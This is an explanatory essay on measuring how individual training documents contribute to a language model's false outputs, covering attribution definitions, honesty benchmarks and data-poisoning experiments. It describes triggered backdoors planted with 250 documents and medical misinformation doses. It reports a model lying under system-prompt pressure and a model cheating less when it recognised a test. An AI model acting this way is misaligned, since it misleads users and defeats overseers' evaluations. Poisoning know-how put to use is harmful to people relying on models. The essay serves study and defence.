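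General benchmarks are even less informative about a single falsehood. Training Qwen3.5-9B on statements that Beijing is the capital of Spain lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from 77.35% to 72.97%. Training it on the true statement instead lowered its accuracy to 73.28%. Only 0.31 points of the fall could be due to the falsehood, and that difference is within sampling error.

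### The bushfire posts

The bushfire study applies several scores to the same real posts. In January 2020, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over allegedly deliberate fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other models on corrected versions or on neutral text, with three seeds for each condition, and gave every model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires.

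After the false posts, 15 of 36 answers said that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. The count varied between seeds from 2 of 12 to 8 of 12. Only seven of the 15 answers included the number 183, and one briefing said that 13 people had been arrested.

New passages varied the number and the legal wording separately to test which part of the posts taught the false arrest claim. Passages about "arrests for arson" produced the claim in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but described charges never produced it. An auditor searching the training data for 183 would therefore miss some passages that teach the claim.

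They also asked the models how many people police had charged, and checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because most of those models had switched to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds.

These results give the false posts several different contributions, shown here in percentage points:

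| Score | After false posts | After neutral text | After corrected posts | Contribution against neutral text | Contribution against corrected posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts arson arrests | 15 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 3 of 36 | +39 | +33 |
| Gives a wrong number of people charged | 17 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 18 of 36 | +42 | −3 |
| Wrong decision from the reported number | 86 of 96 | 68 of 96 | 48 of 96 | +19 | +40 |

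The −3 arises because models trained on the corrected posts talked about charges but often gave the number as 14. The false posts did no more harm than the corrected ones when harm is measured by wrong numbers. If it is measured by decisions, the harm appears twice as large when the false posts are compared with the corrected posts rather than with neutral text, partly because models trained on neutral text often guessed 133 anyway. The exact figures deserve little weight because the samples are small and each reply counts twice in the last row.

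### Lies

Scoring a lie requires measuring the model's belief as well as its statement. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures both by questioning the model twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to say something false.

Scale Labs' *MASK* public leaderboard page describes how the benchmark scores lying. The tester asks the model a direct question three times in a neutral setting. If the answers agree and are consistent with the model's replies to two related questions, the agreed answer counts as its belief. The tester also uses a separate prompt to pressure the model to lie, such as a request to continue a draft containing a falsehood or to defend a false story to a customer. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if its claim differs from the belief and as honest if the two match.

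The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasive replies and cases where the model has no stable belief count as not lying, so a model can improve its score by becoming vaguer or less consistent. Together these make up roughly 25–35% of replies. One of the benchmark's developers defended the rule in a discussion of the team's summary of *The MASK Benchmark*, arguing that a model that always evades tells no outright lies. The extraction step adds some error. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, the judging models agreed with human annotators 86.4% of the time.

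Ren and colleagues found that larger models held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. On the leaderboard, which mostly covers models from 2024 and 2025, scores range from about 42% to 96%. The replication project tested seven newer models. Most fit the pattern of greater accuracy without greater honesty, but two were much more honest than the earlier trend would predict.

Progress has not been steady since. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored lower than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the Moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) called for it. Its written reasoning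 described the claims as false but the requests as low-harm. Removing web pages about the Moon hoax from the training data would probably do little to change this, since the model already identifies the hoax claims as false.

The same system card describes a separate audit in which other AI models held thousands of simulated conversations with Mythos 5.1. That audit found it somewhat more honest than earlier models. The two results are compatible, because the audit looked for unprompted deception, while MASK pressures models to lie. But a developer using both tests to check whether a batch of training data had made the model less honest could get opposite answers.

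Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The task measured cheating, so the figures do not apply to MASK, but they are a reason to doubt that honesty scores from obvious tests describe how models behave in ordinary use.

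When lies are scored against a model's beliefs, the four Corvane pages can make the model give more false answers but tell fewer lies. Suppose a tour company's system prompt pushes the model to credit Eiffel with designing the lighthouse. Without the pages, the model believes the local engineer designed it but names Eiffel in 40 of 100 replies, and those 40 are lies. With the pages, it believes Eiffel was the designer and names him in 95 replies, and those 95 count as honest. Even if the other five all name the engineer and so count as lies, the pages have raised the rate of false answers by 55 percentage points and cut the rate of lying by 35.

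## How is one example's contribution defined?

Researchers define contribution in at least five ways, which can give different numbers for the same page and model without any of them being wrong. To compare them, suppose that ten web pages, not four, credit Eiffel with the Corvane lighthouse, and that the model makes the false claim if and only if its training data include at least three of the ten. Real models have no such sharp cut-off, but assuming one keeps the arithmetic exact.

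D is the set of all ten pages, S is any subset of D, and i is a single page. The other training data stays fixed. The score v(S) is 1 if a model trained on S and the other training data makes the claim, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Definition | Formula | Question | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | v(D) − v(D − i) | Would the claim disappear without this page? | 0 |
| Add-one effect | v(i) − v(no pages) | Would this page alone teach the claim? | 0 |
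| Shapley value | Average of v(S + i) − v(S) over all orders of adding the pages | What is this page's share of the total effect? | 0.1 |
| Group effect | v(D) − v(D − G) | What changes if the whole group G goes? | 1 for all ten pages |
| Datamodel weight | θᵢ in v(S) ≈ θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over the pages in S | How much does this page add, on average, in random selections of the data? | 0.07 if each selection holds half the data |

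### One page at a time

The leave-one-out effect is zero because the nine remaining pages still meet the threshold, and the add-one effect is zero because one page alone is two pages short of it. An auditor could run both tests on every page and find no cause, although the ten pages together are the only cause. The problem gets worse as the training set grows. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) points out that removing one example among billions is unlikely to change a model's outputs measurably, so the contribution of a single example may not be well defined.

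The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding the ten pages one at a time in a random order and training a new model from scratch after each addition. The answer changes when the third page arrives, so that page gets all the credit for that order. Each page comes third in a tenth of the orders, which makes its value 0.1. The general formula for n pages is

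φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [v(S + i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, s)

The sum covers every selection S of the other pages, where s is the number of pages in S and C(n − 1, s) is the number of selections of that size. In the example, page i changes the score only when S has exactly two pages. There are 36 such selections, each adding 1/36, so the sum is 1 and the value is 1/10.

Ghorbani and Zou justify this formula with three conditions. An example that never changes the score gets zero. Two examples that always have the same effect get the same value. If the score is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each. The leave-one-out effect also meets all three conditions as they state them, although they write that it doesn't. It fails to meet a different condition, that the shares add up to the total, which game theorists need to prove that the Shapley value is unique. The ten Shapley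 values add up to 1, while the ten leave-one-out effects add up to 0.

### Groups and random selections

The group effect compares the real model with one trained without the whole group. The model keeps making the claim until any eight of the ten pages are removed. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that the total effect of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their individual effects.

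A group estimate near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that every member matters little or that large opposing effects cancel out (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026, *Groups Don't Move as One*). A group containing the ten false pages and ten that debunk them might have no overall effect, yet removing just one of the two sets could change the model's answer.

A datamodel tries to predict the result of training on any selection of the data. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures. For each test image, they recorded how far each classifier favoured the right label over the strongest wrong one. They then fitted a linear function to predict this margin by adding a weight for each training image in the selection. For new random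 halves, its predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of actual training. The sum of a group's weights also predicts the effect of removing that group. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.96 for groups of 10 to 1,280 images.

A page's weight depends on the share of the data included in each random selection. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) that an example's weight in the best linear fit equals its average individual effect over the random selections. A Corvane page has an effect only when exactly two of the other nine are in the selection. If each page is selected independently with probability α, the chance of this is 36α²(1 − α)⁷. The weight is therefore 0.30 when α is 20%, 0.07 when it is 50% and 0.001 when it is 75%. Averaged over all values of α from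 0 to 1, the weight is exactly 0.1, the Shapley value.

Ilyas and colleagues explain why datamodel weights depend on selection size. Large selections nearly always contain enough of a group of similar examples that the output hardly varies, so no single example gets much weight, even if the group matters a great deal. Smaller selections sometimes miss most of the group, and the fit then spreads the group's effect over its members. But small selections are worse at isolating the few examples behind an unusual output. Because selection size is part of the definition of a datamodel weight, an auditor's report of the weight is incomplete without it.

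In the ten-page case, the linear function also fits badly. With α at 50%, it predicts a score of 0.59 for a model trained on none of the pages and 1.30 for one trained on all ten, but the true scores are 0 and 1.

### Duplicates and thresholds

Much of this disagreement comes from scoring the claim as yes or no. Saunshi and colleagues also studied a gradual threshold, where the probability of an answer follows an S-shaped curve as related examples accumulate. Suppose each Corvane page adds 2 nats to the log-odds of the false answer, starting from −5. The probability of that answer is then 0.7% with no pages, 5% with one, 73% with three and almost 100% with ten.

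On the log-odds scale, every page contributes 2 nats under all four individual definitions, and the group contributes 20. Adding one page to clean data raises the probability of the false answer by 4 percentage points, while removing one of ten lowers it by about 0.0002 percentage points. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this difference between the scales may be why the linear fit worked so well for image classifiers, since Ilyas and colleagues fitted a margin similar to log-odds rather than a probability.

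Log-odds remove the disagreement only if each page adds the same amount, and duplicates probably don't. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes two training examples that each halve the loss. The first cuts it from 100 to 50, and the second only from 50 to 25. Reversing their order would swap their contributions. A method that follows a single training run tends to credit the earlier duplicate, although the later one would have had the same effect in its place.

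Duplicates also produce opposite errors depending on whether someone adds or removes them. If a single page were enough to teach the claim, each of the ten would have an add-one effect of 1, for a total of 10, and a leave-one-out effect of 0, for a total of 0. The true group effect is 1. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, derive approximate formulas with the same pattern:

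- effect of removing a group ≈ sum of its members' removal effects + interaction term
- effect of adding a group ≈ −(the same sum) + interaction term

The effect here is a change in loss, for example on the false sentence that credits Eiffel. The interaction term is a sum over pairs of examples, and a pair adds a positive number when both examples change the model in ways that affect the loss similarly. For near-duplicates, the term is positive in both formulas. Removing ten similar pages therefore raises the loss on the false sentence by more than the sum of their separate effects, and adding them lowers it by less than that sum.

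A page's contribution can change even when the page stays the same. If seven of the ten pages disappear from the web before the next crawl, the leave-one-out effect of each remaining page rises from 0 to 1, and its Shapley value rises from a tenth to a third. If other sites instead make ten more copies, the Shapley value of each original page falls to a twentieth.

The size of a contribution also depends on the unit chosen. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units ranging from single tokens to whole domains of training data. If one website published nine of the Corvane pages and a local newspaper published the tenth, the newspaper's share is 0.1 when the unit is a page. Its share is zero when the unit is a publisher, because its page makes no difference with or without the website's nine. Ghorbani and Zou's definition allows either unit, and they used it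 to value data from individual patients and from 22 British health centres.

### Debugging, blame and deletion requests

An engineer who wants the model to stop making the claim needs to measure a group effect, and ideally to find the smallest group whose removal works. Ilyas and colleagues searched for such groups for 300 test images. For about half of the images, removing a group of 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to make the average classifier choose the wrong label. There may be more than one smallest group. In the Corvane case, removing any eight pages is enough, which gives 45 equally small groups, so it would be wrong to call one of them "the eight pages responsible".

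Ranking pages by their individual effects is a poor way to find a group of pages that repeat the same falsehood. Guu and colleagues warn that a standard approximation to the leave-one-out effect splits the credit among redundant examples. A hundred examples that all teach the same essential thing can each rank below one example that teaches something minor but unique. So an engineer who inspects only the top of the list is likely to miss the most widely copied falsehoods. Leave-one-out works better for an error with a single source, such as a misplaced decimal point in the only table of doses.

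The Shapley value is useful for dividing blame or costs because the shares add up to the whole effect and identical pages get equal shares. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) proposes it for dividing profits among people who supply data and for setting compensation after a data breach. But it does not measure fault, so the page that invented the Eiffel story gets the same 0.1 as a page that copied it in good faith. If the inventor had never published, the nine copies would not exist and the model would not make the claim, which would make the inventor responsible for the whole effect. None of the five definitions covers this, because they all start from the finished dataset and ignore how one document led to another. Courts also have their own rules for cases where each of several causes was enough to produce the harm.

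Deletion requests can have two aims. A publisher who wants a page taken out of the training data is asking for the model that would exist without it, so leave-one-out is the right comparison. A value of zero means that removing the page would not change the model's answer. A person who wants a false statement to stop, like noyb's complainants, is asking about the whole group of pages that caused it, if such a group exists.

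Confusing these two aims could leave a falsehood in place permanently. If the ten publishers each asked for deletion and the company granted the requests one by one, the first seven deletions would change nothing, and the model would stop making the claim after the eighth. If the company instead refused to delete any page with a leave-one-out effect of zero, it would refuse all ten requests, because each page's effect stays at zero while the others remain.

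An example's contribution also depends on which model is meant. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes an example's effect on one particular trained model from its average effect across newly trained models, which differ from one another by chance. Someone complaining about a chatbot's answer presumably means the model that produced it, while a company deciding what to leave out of its next model's training data needs the average.

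### Removing a page or correcting it

All five definitions compare a page with its absence. Ilyas and Engstrom describe a dataset as a list of weights, one per example, where zero means the example is left out and a larger number means that it counts for more in training. A correction doesn't fit on that scale, because no weight turns Eiffel's name into the local engineer's. To represent it, the engineer has to treat the corrected page as a separate example, and replace the false page i with the corrected page c:

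v(D) − v(D − i + c) = [v(D) − v(D − i)] + [v(D − i) − v(D − i + c)]

The first bracket is the leave-one-out effect of the false page. The second is the benefit of adding a true page to what remains.

The difference between removing and correcting pages can be large. Suppose the model credits Eiffel only when the false pages outnumber the true ones by at least three. With no true pages, the threshold is the same as before, so changing the answer by removal still means removing eight pages. Correcting four is enough, because that leaves six false pages and four true ones. Removing those four would not have changed the answer, so the whole effect of the correction comes from the true statements.

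Ilyas and colleagues measured a similar gap by making correct data wrong. Removing about 200 training images was enough to change the predicted label of half the test images, and mislabeling just 35 had the same effect. A false label pushes the classifier towards a particular wrong answer, while removing an image only reduces support for the right one.

Removing a page also removes its correct information, which a correction would keep. A page with a false claim about Corvane may also give the correct height of the lighthouse and the times of the tides, and deleting the page deletes those facts from the training data too. Removal is still the fairer comparison for assigning blame, since it doesn't blame a publisher for lacking the benefits that another text would have brought. A developer choosing how to fix the next model needs a comparison with a change they could actually make, which may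 well be a correction.

### When the model produces its own training data

The definitions so far assume that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. This is not true in reinforcement learning, where the model produces some of its own training data, so removing an example can change the later ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls the comparison a replay if the model trained without the example uses the original model's answers, and an intervention if it trains on new answers of its own. The same question and answer can also occur twice in training and have different effects, because the model changes in between. The definition therefore applies to one occurrence of an example, not to its text.

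A replay and an intervention can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an example did harm. Suppose a fine-tuning example names Eiffel as the designer and raises the rate of that false answer from 3% to 40%. Reinforcement learning follows, with a grader that penalises false answers. The model now outputs "Eiffel" often enough to be penalised many times, and the rate falls to 0.1%. Without the example, the model outputs "Eiffel" so rarely that it never does so on the few test prompts about Corvane. The grader then has nothing to penalise, and the rate stays at 3%.

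In an intervention, the final error rate is 0.1% with the false example and 3% without it, so the example lowered the rate by 2.9 percentage points. In a replay, the altered model receives the same penalised "Eiffel" answers, although it would hardly ever have written them. If the penalties lower the log-odds by as much as they did originally, its error rate falls from 3% to about 0.005%. The replay therefore compares 0.1% with 0.005%, and by this measure the example raised the error rate by about 0.1 points.

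These figures are invented, but *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that such reversals can occur in a much simpler setting. A learner chooses twice between two options with unknown payoffs, and for some payoffs the replay gives a negative effect while the intervention gives a positive one. When each training step is small and the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option, the gap between the two results shrinks with the square of the step size, so a replay approximates the intervention well. The invented case doesn't meet the second condition, because the model almost never gives the false answer.

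A replay needs only the saved training log, while an intervention needs new answers and new scores. The same work proves that an intervention's result can't in general be calculated from replays, even replays of every possible sequence of later data, because they don't show how altering the model would change its later training data.

As an exception, the developer can use the log in place of new data if the model affects later data only through its own answers and the developer knows the probability of each answer. The developer then gives more weight to answers the altered model would have produced more often, and less to the others. The original model must also have had some chance of giving every answer the altered model might give. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader could meet these conditions. Training on conversations with the public probably would not, because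 people ask different questions after a bad answer and the developer doesn't know how those questions would have changed.

A developer can reduce the computation by letting the altered model generate new data for only a limited number of rounds and using the original log after that. The error is then the effect of the later data changes this leaves out. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* gives an upper bound on this error, which a developer could use to choose the number of rounds. But the bound depends on how strongly each update carries forward and how much the later data respond to it, and a developer would first have to measure or bound both for a real language model.

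## How much does reading a false document change a model?

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to add it to the training data and see how the model changes. The experimenter then knows when, how often and in what wording it appeared in training. If the document describes something invented, the model can't have learned about it anywhere else.

### The jump and the decline

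In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues (a different team from the Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues of the fact-tracing study) developed a design that later researchers reused. They took copies of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at three points in pretraining. They resumed training on the original data in the original order, adding only 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars.

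The models trained on 40 of the passages once, on 40 others ten times in identical wording, and on the last 40 ten times in varied wording. Repeated passages appeared every 100 steps, each step being one update on about 4 million tokens. Every passage had 15 test sentences. Five copied a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine several of the passage's facts. Each test sentence's score was the log-probability of its closing words.

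Let ℓ(q, t) be that score for test sentence q at step t. The model meets the passage for the i-th time at step tᵢ, and the score peaks at step pᵢ, within the next 50 steps. The peak comes a little late because the training program carries part of each update over into the following ones. The two measures are:

- effectivity: E(q, i) = ℓ(q, pᵢ) − ℓ(q, tᵢ)
- retainability: R(q, t) = [ℓ(q, pₙ + t) − ℓ(q, t₁)] / [ℓ(q, pₙ) − ℓ(q, t₁)]

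Effectivity is the jump in the score after one exposure. Retainability is the share of the total gain from all n exposures that remains t steps after the last peak. If the score is −8 nats before the first exposure and −7.6 at the peak that follows, the effectivity is 0.4. If ten exposures bring the score to −5 and it later falls to −6.5, the model has kept 1.5 of the 3 nats it gained, so the retainability is 0.5.

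The score jumped after each exposure and partly fell back before the next, so the models learned a repeated fact gradually. The first exposure produced the largest jump, and later jumps were all about the same size. The 7B model gained more per exposure than the 1B model, but a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and the two had similar effects by the end.

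Forgetting was quick at first and then slow. Chang and colleagues describe it as a power law, although the formula they fit is a straight line against the logarithm of time:

loss of R between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ count steps since the last peak. For the 7B model, a was between 0.14 and 0.26. At a = 0.21, the model loses 42% of its peak gain between step 10 and step 1,000, and would lose another 42% by step 100,000.

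If these lines are extended to zero, the 7B model loses the whole gain between 72 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens after the last exposure, depending on the wording, the kind of test sentence and the stage of training. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn a fact if the gaps between its appearances are longer than this, however long training lasts. The four Corvane pages, scattered at random through the 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, would be more than a trillion tokens apart on average. On this account, the model would forget nearly all of each page before it reached the next, and only a page near the end of training would have much effect on the finished model.

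That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The experiment followed the models for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, after the last exposures, less than a tenth of the shortest of those distances. The distance also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the jumps were larger but the gains vanished dozens of times sooner. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, slowed forgetting.

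Effectivity only compares the model with itself a few steps earlier, so it also isn't the leave-one-out effect. Retainability comes closer because it measures how much of the jump remains. But both measure log-probability, and Chang and colleagues did not test what the models wrote when asked about the fortieth government of Mars.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Those 2,500 steps took about three days on eight data-centre GPUs, and training a model from scratch takes far longer. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the compute needed per experiment by putting ten planting experiments into a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments altered 1.8%. They compared it with the published OLMo 2 model, which had the same training without the experiments. On 10,000 benchmark questions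 unrelated to the experiments, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%.

In one of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted texts about invented entities, as Chang and colleagues had. They did not fix the dose (the number of times the claim appears in training), because they wanted to find the dose that produces a chosen level of knowledge. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability the model gave to the invented facts and adjusted how often the texts would appear. The final probability was 0.05, against a target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of questions about the entities correctly.

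In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk planted benchmark questions with their correct answers in the training data and measured how much this inflated the model's accuracy on them. Four copies of each question added about one percentage point, and 144 copies added 19. The effect was larger in larger models. The planted answers were true, so they conflicted less with the rest of the training data than false claims would.

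Experiments can share a run only if they don't change each other's results. To check this before pretraining, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on a high dose of one experiment's data, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and found no significant effect of one on another. The same test did detect links between ordinary benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge set by 6.2 points.

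They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, as they would if each tested a different page making the same false claim. One run could measure the combined effect of the Corvane pages, alongside the effect of an unrelated rumour about a bridge, but not the effect of each Corvane page.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the effect of planted documents depends on their number or on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The models learned from these documents to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

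Souly and colleagues counted a model as successfully altered if the trigger raised the perplexity of its text, a measure of how unpredictable the words are, by more than 50. They saw this at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200.

The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the tokens for a standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn more from each example, as they did in the OLMo experiment, which would offset the dilution. But when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary text fourfold for the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, without changing model size, the results stayed similar.

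The number of documents also seems to have mattered more than their spacing. The 100 documents that failed came about once every 120 million tokens in the training of a standard 600-million-parameter model. The 250 that succeeded were further apart, coming about once every billion tokens in the training of the 13-billion-parameter model.

Further training on clean data weakened the effect. In a related experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and continued pretraining slowly reduced how often it did so. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, much like the rate at which models forget invented facts. The altered behaviour also did not persist through the later stages of training in these tests.

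Triggered gibberish is very different from a believed falsehood because the trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so no ordinary text contradicts what they teach about it. In contrast, every page that names the local engineer contradicts a false page about Corvane. If a developer doubles the size of a web crawl, the number of true pages may double too, and a fixed number of false ones could lose influence. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether other behaviours need more documents.

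Fine-tuning experiments on misbehaviour give some reason to expect a difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained some models on bad examples that contained a trigger, mixed with 30,000 ordinary instruction examples that did not. The ordinary examples removed the misbehaviour on prompts without the trigger. On prompts with the trigger, the misbehaviour remained and in some cases became more frequent, probably because the contrast between the two kinds of example teaches the model when the bad behaviour applies. The share of bad examples in the training data is therefore not enough to predict how often a model will misbehave on a given kind of prompt.

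### Vaccine misinformation

In January 2025, Alber and co-authors, a group led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, published a study in *Nature Medicine* of falsehoods that affect a model's answers without a trigger. They used GPT-3.5 to write medical misinformation and put it into copies of The Pile, a large public training dataset. In the first versions, according to TechSpot, the misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three medical topics. The resulting models gave more false information on that topic and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

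The group then tested lower doses, using misinformation about vaccines. At 0.01% of the training text, more than 10% of the answers contained wrong information, according to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. At 0.001%, more than 7% still did. The lower dose meant replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, using 2,000 articles, Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports. That works out to about 500 tokens per article. These two doses are shares of all the training text, while TechSpot describes the earlier ones as shares of the text on a topic, so the two sets of doses can't be compared directly.

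A model trained on the clean dataset also gives some harmful answers, so the 2,000 articles account for only part of the 7%. The group reported an increase of 4.8%, which could mean percentage points or a relative rise. The table shows the results of both readings, which differ greatly. For these calculations, "more than 7%" and "more than 10%" are taken as exactly 7% and 10%, and all the figures are assumed to come from the same test.

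| Meaning of "4.8% increase" | Harmful answers without the articles | Contribution at 0.001% | Contribution at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.2% | 4.8 points | 7.8 points |
| Relative rise | 6.7% | 0.3 points | 3.3 points |

On the first interpretation, ten times as many articles cause only 1.6 times as much harm, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. On the second, they cause about ten times as much harm, so the curve is close to a straight line. Determining the curve's shape requires the clean model's rate of harmful answers as well as the rate at each dose.

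*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the rates may not apply to ordinary patients' questions. The altered models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

Alber and co-authors also estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the false articles must still make up 0.001% of the training data. If the number of articles mattered instead of their share, as it did for triggered gibberish, about 2,000 would be enough for the larger model too. The two estimates differ by a factor of 20 for this model, and by more for newer models with larger training sets.

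### False facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short, so experiments can test more quantities of false documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generated documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, written as though one false fact were true. They used 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Another language model judged whether the fine-tuned model's answers fitted the false version or the true one, and ambiguous answers were excluded.

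The false belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000 it was strong for the more plausible claims, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival league. For claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, further documents continued to strengthen the belief. On most measures, the probability the model gave to each of 24 false claims before fine-tuning explained about 60% of the variation in how well it learned them. A document's contribution therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned. Corvane is obscure, so a model would have learned little that contradicts a false page about its lighthouse.

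These models needed thousands of documents even though the planted text made up half of the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents, which made up less than a thousandth of a percent of their training data. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a developer who knew only what share of the data was planted would have predicted that these models would need fewer documents than Souly's.

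Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter:

- **Repetition.** For plausible claims, they could use far fewer distinct documents and repeat them more often, with no loss of effect. For one very implausible claim, cutting the number from 40,000 to 2,000 in this way lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%.
- **Variety.** A wider range of document types made little difference to direct questions. It greatly increased the use of the false fact in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget after learning the wrong oven temperature.
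- **Apparent authority.** Attributing the claims to real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Direct and consistent statement of the claim mattered much more.

If the last result holds for pretraining, an engineer looking for the most influential Corvane page has no reason to start with the most reputable website.

Two studies from 2026 also examine untriggered text. Tian and Rizoiu followed false statements through to the decisions that depend on them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes pretraining experiments on bias towards one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, at doses of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of tokens. Its score compares the probability of a sentence favouring one company with the probability of the same sentence after the names are swapped. This measures a preference, which can shift without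 the model asserting anything false.

### The shape of the dose curve

The experiments that report more than one dose cover very different behaviours:

| Experiment | Planted text | Lower dose | Higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Correct answers to test questions | 4 copies: about +1 point | 144 copies: +19 points |
| Souly and colleagues | Triggered gibberish | 100 documents: no success | 250 or 500 documents: success at every model size |
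| Alber and co-authors | Vaccine misinformation | 0.001% of tokens: over 7% of answers wrong or harmful | 0.01% of tokens: over 10% |
| Slocum and colleagues | False facts in fine-tuning | 2,000 documents: belief only beginning to emerge | 10,000 documents: strong belief in plausible claims |

The results for both the gibberish and the fine-tuned facts show something like a threshold, below which the planted text seems to do nothing. This is probably partly due to how the researchers scored the behaviour. In the OLMo experiment, the gain in log-probability was roughly constant from the second exposure onwards, with no sign of a threshold. As in the Corvane log-odds example, a steady rise like this may not change a model's top answer until the false answer overtakes the true one. Chang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for when facts begin to appear in a model's output, but they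 did not test it.

Answers probably follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, which is flat at the top, while log-odds rise in closer to a straight line, at least over short stretches of training where the model forgets little. The evidence is piecemeal, and none of these experiments tracks one ordinary false claim through pretraining from a single copy to thousands. An engineer would need the curve from such an experiment for the Corvane pages.

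### Why the average misleads

Dividing a group result by the number of documents doesn't show how much one document contributes. If 250 documents are enough to make a model produce gibberish, the average is 0.4% of the effect per document. At that rate, 100 documents should produce 40% of the effect, but Souly and colleagues saw no success with 100. With 500 documents, the average drops to 0.2% each, which implies that any 250 of them contribute half the effect. Yet removing 250 would not reduce success at all, because the 250 left would still be enough.

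The average effect per document is the height of the dose curve divided by the dose. The effect of adding or removing one document is the slope of the curve at the dose the model received. These are equal at every dose only if the curve is a straight line through zero. The slope is close to zero below a threshold and on the flat top, but in between it can be many times the average. In the ten-page example, the simplest case, each page's share was a tenth, but its leave-one-out effect was zero.

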